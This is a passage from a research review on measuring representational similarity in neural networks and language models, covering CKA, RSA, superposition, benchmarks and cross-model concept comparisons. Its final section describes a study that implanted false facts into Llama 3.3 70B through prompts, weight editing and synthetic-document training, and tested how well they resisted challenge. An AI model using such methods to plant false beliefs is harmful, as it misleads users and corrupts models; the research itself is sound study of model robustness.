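Two networks both compute XOR perfectly, but the CKA between their layers is only 0.20. The first network gives 0, 1 and 1, 0 the same representation but separates 0, 0 from 1, 1, while the second does the opposite. Each discards information that the other keeps, so no map, linear or otherwise, can convert one layer into the other. XOR accounts for just a third of the variance in each layer, even though computing XOR is the layer's only purpose. The rest separates inputs that have the same answer.

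To test whether this explained their results, Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance that depended on the hard feature's four inputs, in any pattern. This alone did not close the gap between the easy and hard features. With the same count, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature had slightly more variance than the easy one.

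Low prominence therefore doesn't show that a network learned a concept shallowly. The network may have learned it late, or computing it may have taken intermediate steps that spread the variance over several directions. A concept such as honesty, which depends on combining many facts about a situation, could easily have low prominence for the second reason.

A feature's prominence also depended on properties that had little to do with its role. Features present in 10% of the examples had less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Some of this difference is automatic, since a two-valued feature with a fixed distance between its values has a variance proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of examples with the feature. This is 0.09 for 10% and 0.25 for 50%. In transformers, features tended to have more variance if the model had to output them earlier or if they had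 more possible values. For example, which noun was the subject of a sentence tended to have more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural.

The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour faster. With one common training algorithm, randomly switching off some units during training produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. So a researcher can't correct a similarity score by assuming that it always understates difficult concepts.

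### Which networks look alike

Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on only one of the two features and compared them using RSA. Networks that computed both features appeared very similar to those that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature barely resembled one another, even though they had all learned the same task.

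The four-sentence example had the same problem, but its nine-to-one ratio of topic variance to politeness variance was arbitrary. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, ordinary training produced a ratio of about ten to one.

The problem was worse when every network had several features to learn. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on several hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on several easy features of the same inputs. A researcher who treated the similarity between independently trained hard-feature networks as the highest achievable would have concluded that the easy-feature networks matched them as well as any network could, even though the easy-feature networks could not perform the hard tasks at all.

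A measure that ignores variance wouldn't solve this. A network with two outputs can use at most two directions of its penultimate layer to produce them, so a measure that counted every direction equally would mostly compare directions that don't affect the outputs. Interventions on the activations help show whether a model uses a given direction, but researchers often use methods that favour high variance to choose which directions to test, and may never test the one that carries the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising a model's behaviour as completely as possible, so that researchers know when some of it remains unexplained.

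Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use a concept at every step even though no linear probe could find it. Homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, so trained networks are unlikely to resemble it closely.

Prominence is still relevant to what a network does. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' representations, using labels that either feature could predict equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A prominent concept may therefore have more influence on what a model learns next, which would make prominence somewhat related to generality.

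### Semantic structure that fades during training

The same concept can also be prominent at one stage of training and much less so later. Researchers have observed *neural collapse* in classifiers trained for a long time on data where each input has one correct label and all labels are equally common. In the last layer, inputs with the same label end up with nearly identical representations, and the representations of different labels end up equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs. Most long passages in a language model's training data occur only once, and so have only one correct next word. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) asked how language models could still come to represent similarities in meaning.

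Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input consisted of an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of circle, square, triangle or star. The model had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle", and nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star. They used RSA to compare the last layer with two reference tables, one showing how many properties each pair of inputs shared and the other showing only whether the pair had the same label.

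Early in training, the correlation with the table of shared properties was close to 1 for some models. It then declined, while the correlation with the label table rose. Both changes were clearest in the largest models. The overall pattern was the same in the other two languages, one with simple sentences and one with nested structures, although the narrowest models kept more of their semantic structure in the nested language.

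Predicting the label still required colour, so this decline doesn't mean that the models had stopped encoding it. If the last layer matched the table of shared properties exactly, colour would account for 40% of its variance. After complete collapse, with all eight labels equally far apart, colour would account for only a seventh. In either case, a linear probe could separate red from blue without error.

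Semantic structure often remained visible in earlier layers, where the labels had less influence. A study that compared only the last layer before and after further training might therefore report that a concept had become shallower when the model had become more specialised in producing its output. It's unclear how often this happens in real language models. Zhao and colleagues' models saw the same examples up to 10,000 times and made one prediction per example, while language models typically see most of their training text once.

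### Features stored in overlapping directions

Networks can represent more features than they have units by storing them in overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. This works if only a few features are present in any one input, because the combined pattern is then usually enough to identify them. If two networks contain the same features but overlap them differently, their similarity score falls.

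*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) uses *soft matching*, which pairs the units of two networks so that their activities correlate as strongly as possible. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and its partner responds equally to that feature and two unrelated ones, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if both networks contain all three features.

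Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting points, but they combined the features they shared in different ways. The researchers separated the features with *sparse autoencoders*, which convert a representation into a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero for any input, and learn to reconstruct the original from this list. Ideally, each number corresponds to one feature. Matching these numbers instead of the units raised the scores considerably for networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered the score for networks with 8, perhaps because those networks had fewer features in common.

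Soft matching depends on individual units, so even a rotation can lower its score. RSA with Euclidean distances and CKA ignore rotation, but Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that superposition affects them too. Suppose that three topics, cooking, travel and chess, each occur in a small share of sentences and never together. Three networks store them in two numbers:

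| Topic | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Travel | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Chess | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

A reader can recover all three topics from networks A and B, but network C doesn't represent chess at all. CKA is still higher between A and C (about 0.63) than between A and B (about 0.60), because chess overlaps with one topic in A and a different one in B.

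Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations with many more features. They also proved that when two networks store the same n equally strong, uncorrelated features in m units, in independent random directions, RSA and CKA scores are both roughly m / (m + n). Two networks with the same 40,960 features in 4,096 units would therefore score only about 0.09. Using more test sentences would not help, because the formula gives the score for an unlimited number of them.

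Independent random directions are probably a worst case. Features may overlap in similar ways in real networks with similar designs and training data, which would raise the score. Liu and colleagues found that in pretrained image and language models, the numbers produced by sparse autoencoders matched better than the raw activations did, as their theory predicts.

Sparse autoencoders are therefore a useful addition to a comparison of two models, but they don't remove the bias towards prominent features. They are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that this favours features with high variance. An autoencoder could reconstruct a layer quite accurately and still leave out a feature like the hard one in their experiments.

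### Tests of sensitivity and specificity

Three benchmarks test similarity measures on larger collections of networks, but none tests depth of encoding. The known answers concern how accurate the networks are, what they output, how researchers trained them, or whether people recognise a concept from one network in another. Success on all three wouldn't show that a measure can distinguish a fact that a model applies widely from one it merely repeats.

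*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* evaluates similarity measures the way one would evaluate a medical test. A measure should respond to changes that matter (*sensitivity*) and ignore those that don't (*specificity*). The paper begins with two simple checks on BERT, a language model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

The specificity test compares two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. A version of canonical correlation that gives more weight to larger directions failed the test, because it measured layer 7 of one copy as further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. Under CKA, matching layers in the two copies were closer than layers some distance apart in the same copy.

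The sensitivity test removes principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the measured distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeds the distance between the last layers of two separately trained copies. CKA passed this threshold only after 97% of the components were removed. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance passed the threshold at about 85% removed, with the probe at 70% accuracy, and weighted canonical correlation at about 55%, with the probe at 75%.

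For a more systematic test, the paper takes a collection of representations, picks the one with the highest accuracy on some task, and compares all the others with it. It then calculates the rank correlation between a representation's distance from this reference and its loss of accuracy. The results for language models included the following:

| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted canonical correlation |
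|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting point | Probe for positive reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Components removed and starting point | Probe for positive reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed of the final training stage | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds of all training stages | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random seeds of all training stages | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

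The third row is the most relevant to generality. The models had all learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they did about equally well on ordinary pairs. On pairs designed to expose models that rely on shared words, their accuracy ranged from zero to nearly 60%. Distances between their representations of ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences. This didn't hold for the last two rows, possibly because the models' accuracies varied less there.

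Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three measures. CKA did worse on the tests that removed components, which the paper attributes to CKA's emphasis on the largest components. Procrustes distance gives smaller components more influence.

### Six tests for 24 measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. The language models were BERT, a smaller relative called ALBERT, and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, all trained further to classify sentences.

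Two of the six tests check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others compare groups of models trained in different ways, and check whether models from the same group score as more alike than models from different groups. One of these varies how many training labels are random. Another adds a *shortcut*, an artificial clue to the correct label, and varies how reliable it is. The third varies how much the training inputs are altered while keeping their labels the same. The last test checks whether neighbouring layers of a network score as more alike than distant ones.

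The results below for BERT on film reviews are rank correlations, except in the three tests with groups. In those tests, a result of 1 means that every pair from the same group scored higher than every pair from different groups.

| Test | CKA | RSA | Jaccard similarity | Best of the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
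| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Altered training inputs | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Jaccard similarity, which is related to neighbour overlap, divides the number of neighbours two lists share by the number that appear on either list. Almost every test had a different best measure, and no measure did well in all of them. CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related *distance correlation* for language models, but they stress that the choice should depend on the task.

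The shortcut test matters most for questions about which features a model uses, because it shows whether a score can distinguish models that rely on different features. Many measures did this perfectly for an image network, but none scored above 0.64 for BERT. CKA ranked first in language, but that doesn't make it a reliable way to find out what a language model relies on.

Klabunde and colleagues caution that they could not fully control what the models learned. Two models with the same training and behaviour might still work differently inside, and the benchmark would give a lower score to a measure that detected this difference. Except in the layer test, the benchmark covers only the last layer.

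Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, turn each network's table of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk from one input to another, then compare where walks of several steps lead in two networks. Their method can also combine several layers of a network into one table. They report the best results so far on ReSi's accuracy and prediction tests for language and images. These tests concern what models output rather than which features they use.

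### Translating representations and matching concepts

A similarity score for whole layers doesn't show which concepts two models share. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things researchers may mean when they say models share concepts. *Translation* means that one model's representation of an input can be converted into the other's. *Concept consistency* means that the models' concepts match one to one.

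Suppose one model represents each request as (t, c), where t is 1 for cooking and −1 for travel, and c is 1 for polite and −1 for blunt. Another model represents the same request as (t + c, t − c). Each representation can be converted exactly into the other, and their CKA is 1 because the second is a rotated and enlarged copy of the first. But neither number in the second representation corresponds to politeness. The first number, for example, is 2 for polite cooking requests, −2 for blunt travel requests and 0 for the rest.

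Dhimoila and colleagues' benchmark, *InterVenchA*, uses sparse autoencoders to extract concepts from each model. It then separately scores how well representations translate between the models and whether interventions based on one model's concepts have the expected effects in the other. In theory, either property implies the other if the autoencoders reconstruct each representation perfectly and no two combinations of concepts give the same representation. In practice, training autoencoders for one property did not reliably produce the other.

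On real data, autoencoders trained to match only the overall distribution of representations failed to match individual inputs. Adding known pairs for as little as 1% of the data corrected this.

To check the scores against human judgement, Dhimoila and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated a concept in one model. The participants then chose which of two other sets of images came from the matching concept in the other model. For concepts with high alignment scores, the odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high as for equally well-extracted concepts with low scores, and 2.75 times as high as for concepts from autoencoders trained without alignment. If people were right 50% of the time for the autoencoders trained without alignment, odds 2.75 times as high would mean they were right 73% of the time for the high-scoring concepts. The test used only images, so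 it doesn't establish that people would recognise matching concepts in language models.

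## What comparisons of concepts in language models have found

Nobody knows in advance which features a real language model has learned. Researchers can still train probes to find the layers where a concept can be decoded, or compare how several models, or a model and a group of people, arrange the same inputs. Most of these studies don't modify the model, so they are weak evidence about whether it uses a concept or how strongly the concept's encoding resists change.

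### The layer at which a concept becomes readable

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Concept Depth* that probes could solve simple tasks using representations from shallow layers, but typically needed deeper layers for complex tasks. They used "concept depth" to describe the idea that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers.

Later results fit this idea only loosely. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, truthfulness was clearest in the middle layers, while toxicity and sentiment consolidated later. Truthfulness is hardly simpler than sentiment, so complexity can't be the only factor that determines the layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes identified the current token best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. It cautions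 against assuming that representations progress smoothly from words to meanings across layers.

The layer at which a concept seems to appear also depends on the method used to detect it. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3-8B to detect whether a text is about ambition. A probe trained on vectors averaged over all tokens was 87% accurate at layer 0, before attention had carried any information between tokens. It could presumably rely on individual words associated with ambition.

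The type of probe can matter even more. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a small neural network detected one concept, labelled "sequence", at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, did not detect it until layer 19.

Summary statistics add a further problem. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports the layer with the highest probe accuracy and also a *centre of mass*, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

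CoM = Σ ℓ·a_ℓ / Σ a_ℓ

where a_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ. Take a model with layers 0 to 31 and a two-valued concept, so that guessing gives 50%. If the probe guesses up to layer 15 and is perfect from layer 16 onwards, the centre of mass is 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the probe succeeds only at layer 31, the centre of mass is 0.52, because guesses at the other 31 layers still count. The concept that appears later gets the lower score. Subtracting the 50% first would give 0.76 and 1.

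Even a perfect measurement of the layer where a concept appears would not show how robustly the model represents it. The concept may appear in a late layer only because computing it takes many steps, and the model may not use it at all.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that linear probes recognised 24 programming constructs with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at all 28 layers of a Qwen model, so by this measure the constructs all had the same depth. But when the researchers disabled components specific to particular constructs, the model's predictions became clearly worse for four constructs and marginally worse for two. The effect for `break` did not pass their test.

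### Comparing the shifts that a concept causes

A similarity score for a whole layer reflects the concept being studied along with everything else that varies between sentences. *Contrastive-Difference CKA Reveals Concept-Specific Structural Alignment Across Language Model Architectures* (Gao, 2026) compares only the differences between a model's representations of paired inputs. For politeness, this would mean subtracting the representation of each blunt request from that of its polite version. A thousand pairs would give a table of a thousand differences. CKA would then measure how similar this table is to one made from the same pairs with a second model.

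In the abstract, Gao reports results for six concept domains. In five of them, the score detected concept-specific agreement between models that ordinary CKA could not (p ≤ 0.017). The p-value for the sixth, safety, was 0.08. Two of the domains, code versus natural language and reasoning versus recall, did not rely on *system prompts*, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, so the agreement is not just a shared reaction to the same instruction. If the p-values are uncorrected, however, some of the five results might not meet the threshold of 0.008 that a strict correction for six tests would require.

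Gao found only moderate geometric agreement between models but near-perfect functional transfer of the same concepts. The geometric score is therefore a poor predictor of transfer accuracy, and Gao instead intends it for sorting pairs of models into broad regimes and spotting unusual architectures. It identified Gemma as an outlier with an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Results from a single pair of 70-billion-parameter models suggested that agreement may grow with scale, but Gao asks for replication with more models of that size.

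The abstract does not specify how Gao centred the differences, and the meaning of the score depends on the centring. In the layer (3t, c), subtracting the blunt version of a request from the polite one gives (0, 2), whether the request is about cooking or travel. The average difference is also (0, 2), so the centring in standard CKA turns every difference into zero and the score is undefined.

Shifts in a real model would vary a little from pair to pair, and centred CKA would measure only this variation. Suppose two models both shift every polite request by about 2 in the same direction, with small variations unrelated between the models. With enough pairs, their score would be about 0, although both encode politeness perfectly. If both models instead shifted cooking requests by 2.01 and travel requests by 1.99, the score would be 1, because CKA ignores how large the variation is.

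Leaving out the centring causes the opposite problem, because unrelated differences can then get a perfect score. If every difference in one model is (0, 2) and every difference in another is (5, 0), the inner products are all 4 in the first table and all 25 in the second. The cosine between the two tables is 1, and it would still be 1 if the second model's shift reflected the number of words rather than politeness.

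The shared part of such shifts can be large. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the representations of about 1,000 words change when a neutral prompt is replaced by, for example, one about the feelings the word evokes. The spread they report implies that a typical word's shift is about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, so very roughly 40% to 60% of its squared length lies along that direction. Centring would discard this part. Shifts caused by changing the prompt may not resemble those for politeness or safety.

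Subtracting the average can be sensible. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) do so in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* because moving a word to a later position in a list changes its representation whatever the list is about. A system prompt could likewise shift every representation for reasons unrelated to the concept. But if a concept causes the same shift everywhere, as the simplest linear account implies, centring removes the shift that a probe or an intervention would normally rely on. This might explain why Gao found better functional transfer than geometric agreement, but confirming it would require comparing centred and uncentred versions.

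Two vectors can also point in similar directions without working interchangeably. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies *function vectors*, directions that make a model perform a task when a researcher adds them to its activations. Some pairs of vectors from differently worded prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.80, yet adding the vector from one prompt gave less than 40% accuracy with the other prompt. Across all tasks, the correlation between geometric alignment and successful transfer was close to zero in most of the six models.

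Successful transfer does not prove that models share concepts either. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found that linear maps between models preserved performance on several tasks only when they connected the last one or two layers. The paper attributes this to similarities in how models prepare their outputs, and does not treat it as evidence of shared reasoning.

### Two very different estimates of agreement

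Hu and colleagues also compared how models arrange concepts, and found CKA above 0.7 between most pairs. A small replication that an independent researcher posted on an online forum found only about 0.05 to 0.2 between model families. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Hu and colleagues | Forum replication |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 from six families, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | 6 from four families, 1 to 3 billion parameters |
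| Inputs | About 100 at a time: different words in one template, or one word in different Wikipedia passages | 10,000 general texts |
| Layers compared | Layers at the same relative depth | All 81 pairs from nine depths in each model |
| CKA between families | Above 0.7 for most pairs of models | 0.05 to 0.11 on average, 0.18 to 0.22 at best |

The estimator doesn't explain the gap, because both studies used debiased CKA. Averaging explains only a small part of it. The forum replication's averages include comparisons between early layers of one model and late layers of another, which Hu and colleagues left out of their main figure, but even the replication's highest scores were only about 0.2. The method could also produce high scores, since two Llama models of different sizes averaged 0.61 and reached 0.91.

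Model size is probably not the main reason either. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of about a billion parameters from different projects, each trained on a different language. The average CKA on translated sentences was 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. The paper didn't use debiased CKA, but rescaling so that the shuffled score counts as zero still gives about (0.71 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.65.

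The inputs and the choice of token remain as possible explanations for the gap. In Hu and colleagues' templates only the word changes, so its meaning can account for most of the variation. General texts differ in topic, format, style and length, and different models may respond to these differently. A moderate change in the proportion of variance that models share could produce the whole gap. If two layers each have a share p of their variance along one common direction and the rest along a direction unrelated to the other layer's, CKA is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). This is 0.69 when p is 0.6 and 0.20 when p is a third.

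Hu and colleagues also took the vector at the same word in every model. Models may split the same passage of ordinary text into different tokens, so a fixed token position may not fall on the same word in each model. Nobody has yet separated these explanations. Both studies used Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and two Pythia models, so a researcher could easily try by running both sets of inputs through those models.

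The high scores reflect more than the identity of the words. When Hu and colleagues scrambled the templates, keeping the words and their positions, agreement between models fell significantly, more so in deeper layers. Agreement with older word vectors, which give each word one fixed representation, was also lower. So the models share something about how context affects a word. But the score could stay high even if they disagreed completely about one of the hundred words.

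Other measures also give very different impressions. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared how ten models rank the same pairs of texts by distance, and found a mean rank agreement of 0.88. It also trained a probe to sort texts into eight semantic categories. The probe was 72% accurate on the model it was trained on and 66% accurate on other models, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The probe's accuracy on other models is more direct evidence of shared concepts than a similarity score, at least for broad categories.

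*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) found strong agreement between Qwen models of different sizes but only weak agreement between models from different families. It groups a layer's token vectors into clusters of any shape and treats each cluster as a concept. Two layers get a high score if tokens that share a cluster in one also share a cluster in the other. Linear CKA between the layers of Qwen3-8B was so close to its maximum that it hid differences the cluster score revealed.

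However, the cluster score has a high chance level. In a typical layer, about 55% of tokens belonged to no cluster. Under Specht and colleagues' formula, two unrelated groupings with this share of unclustered tokens and many small clusters would score about 0.63. A score of 0.7 would therefore be only about 0.07 above chance.

Specht and colleagues also compared successive training stages of Tülu 3, an openly released model. Its representations changed most during supervised fine-tuning, when the developers trained it on example answers. Later training on preferences and rewards left the early layers largely unchanged.

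### Which properties of sentences models agree on

Changing a single property of the sentences can show whether the agreement between models depends on it. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, did this with 16 models, averaging the vectors over tokens in the next-to-last layer. In their *counterfactual RSA*, the first model's table contains the distances between the original sentences, and the second model's table contains the distance from each original sentence to an altered version of every other sentence. The correlation between the tables falls if the altered property helps to organise both models' representations.

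Changes to logical scope, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", reduced RSA by far the most, from 0.43 to 0.18. Changing who did what to whom, the grammatical structure of clauses, or the order of sentences in a story barely affected it. Wu and Khosla conclude that agreement on those inputs comes largely from shared words.

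The conclusion about agreement is reasonable, but the models may still encode who did what. Suppose that two networks both represent requests as (3t, c), where c is politeness, and that the second receives every request with its politeness reversed. With Euclidean distances, counterfactual RSA falls from 1 to 0.5. If both networks used (t, 3c) instead, it would fall to −0.5. Both pairs of networks encode politeness perfectly, so the size of the drop reflects how prominent politeness is in the representations. "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president" also contain the same words, and averaging over tokens makes any difference between them harder to detect.

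The result for logical scope has a confound, since "nobody" and "a person" are different words. Wu and Khosla point out that the drop was smallest in the first layer and grew towards the middle of the models, which would be surprising if the words alone caused it.

Other tests show that shared words only partly explain the agreement. Paraphrasing the second model's sentences reduced RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling their word order reduced it to 0.22. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences agreed better with the originals than paraphrases did, which fits the idea that early layers mostly represent individual words.

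Wu and Khosla then gave the same unnatural inputs to both models. The RSA score was about 0.48 for ordinary sentences with one invented word, 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for sentences in which invented words replaced the content words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words, which have neither meaning nor sentence structure. Much of the agreement therefore remains even when the inputs are meaningless, perhaps because models respond similarly to spelling and length. A study of shared concepts should use a score like 0.31 as its baseline instead of zero.

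Agreement was also weaker for fine distinctions. On general web text, RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts, but only about 0.10 when Wu and Khosla counted just the closest neighbours. Some of this drop is expected, because close neighbours lie at similar distances, so small disagreements easily change their order.

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compared transformers with *state-space models*, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text, and found that they shared many nearest neighbours at similar relative depths. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can be true because the paper measured neighbour overlap, which ignores how far away the neighbours are. Two models could give a sentence the same ten nearest neighbours in quite different orders.

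### Models that have learned different languages

Comparing models trained on different languages removes most of the shared vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues trained small models with the same architecture on nine languages, one language per model, and gave each model the same sentences in its own language. They averaged the token representations in each sentence, giving later tokens more weight. CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 across all 36 pairs of languages, and 0.17 when they shuffled which sentence went with which translation. On a scale where the shuffled score is 0 and perfect similarity is 1, the average is about 0.73.

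An audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training text, so exposure to English probably doesn't explain the agreement between the models. The score was higher for languages with similar grammar. For example, it was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. It also rose steadily with the amount of training text.

Surface features could explain part of the gap between matched and shuffled sentences. Zhou and colleagues argue that they can't, because both conditions use the same sentences. But translations of long sentences tend to be long, and names and numbers often survive translation, so shuffling breaks these matches too. The increase with training suggests that surface features aren't the whole explanation. Testing untrained models would show how much of the score these features account for.

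Agreement was much lower for individual words. When Zhou and colleagues compared the vectors for matching words in each pair of translations, CKA was 0.38, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. Two models may therefore represent what a sentence is about in similar ways while representing many of its words differently.

Zhou and colleagues also found the rotation that best fitted one model's sentence vectors to another's, then tested it on new sentences. With the rotation, the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. CKA ignores rotation, so its score would be the same in both cases.

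Zhou and colleagues then tried the rotation on facts about capital cities. While a German model processed a sentence about one country, they replaced its vectors for the country's name with rotated vectors for another country from the English model. They did the same with four other languages. The probability of the other country's capital rose in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random vectors and 76% to 98% for vectors from the same model. A rise in probability doesn't necessarily change the answer, and they chose the layer at which to start replacing vectors partly by how well it worked. Even so, the result shows that a model can use another model's representation of a country.

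A model that uses the same weights for two languages may not use the same concepts for both. Specht and colleagues looked for clusters that respond to both the English and Mandarin versions of a sentence. They found the most sharing in Qwen, less in Llama and none in GPT-2, which they included as an English-only comparison.

### Agreement with human judgements

In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested whether models whose representations match human judgements also give answers that match them. They studied 32 models of up to about 9 billion parameters. For each of 2,539 sets of three words, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The researchers counted how often the vectors in each layer of a model favoured the word that the majority chose. They also asked the models trained to follow instructions the same question,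 and counted how often their answers matched the majority's.

These are some of the results for instruction-trained models, with the best layer's score for representations:

| Model | Representations match majority | Answers match majority |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
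| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

An average person matched the majority 82% of the time. The models' representations came close to this at every model size, but their answers did so only in the largest models. Across eleven models, excluding a family that almost never answered in the required format, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.17. The representation scores all lie between 0.77 and 0.82, which leaves little room for a strong correlation, but in practice a good representation score still doesn't predict good answers.

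Searching for the best layer can't account for the high scores. With 2,539 questions, a score near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.008, so picking the highest-scoring of many layers might add 0.02. That is enough to make small differences between models meaningless, but far too little to raise accuracy from chance to 80%.

The smallest models may encode the meanings but fail at choosing between two options. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that small models contain more knowledge than their answers show, and that invalid answers can't fully explain the poor results. For questions about depth, this is a clear case of information that is prominent enough to determine which vectors are closest, but that the model doesn't use reliably when answering.

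Further training can change how the vectors are arranged. After instruction training, the best score for Qwen-2.5-0.5B rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but the best score for Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0.81 to 0.82. How well a model predicts text may also matter. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* links this ability to agreement with people across architectures.

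A model can also score highly and still differ from people in consistent ways. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", but in every model without instruction training, the vector for "cat" was more similar to the one for "rat". Linhardt and colleagues also tested whether the gap between the two similarities was larger when more people agreed on the answer. The correlation was below 0.4 for every model, so a model can match most of the majority's choices without closely reflecting how divided people were.

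## Experiments that implant, remove or disable what a model has learned

Most of the comparisons described so far used unmodified language models. Other researchers have deliberately changed a model by teaching it new facts, training it to forget, or deleting or replacing part of its activations. They can then check whether a measure of the model's representations agrees with how its behaviour changed. This is a much better test of whether the measure shows how deeply a concept is encoded, although only some of these experiments used a similarity score.

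### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They described each fact in several paragraphs, with background and consequences, and then tried three ways of implanting it:

- *Prompting*: Another language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- *Direct editing*: An algorithm called AlphaEdit changed selected weights so that, for example, "the optimal temperature for cake baking" led to 450°F instead of 350°F.
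- *Synthetic documents*: The researchers trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

To test generality, they gave the model tasks only indirectly related to the fact. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

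They also tested how firmly the model held to the facts when challenged. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

The model applied facts implanted by either prompting or synthetic documents to indirect tasks. Facts from synthetic documents mostly survived when challenged, but prompted facts often did not, which shows that a fact can be widely applied without being resistant to change. Direct editing did badly on both kinds of test, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

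Even synthetic documents worked less well for blatant falsehoods. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The same fact could therefore have looked deeply or superficially implanted, depending on which test they used.

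The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference to whether the model noticed that the facts were false, and the model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early on.

### Where the internal test agreed with behaviour

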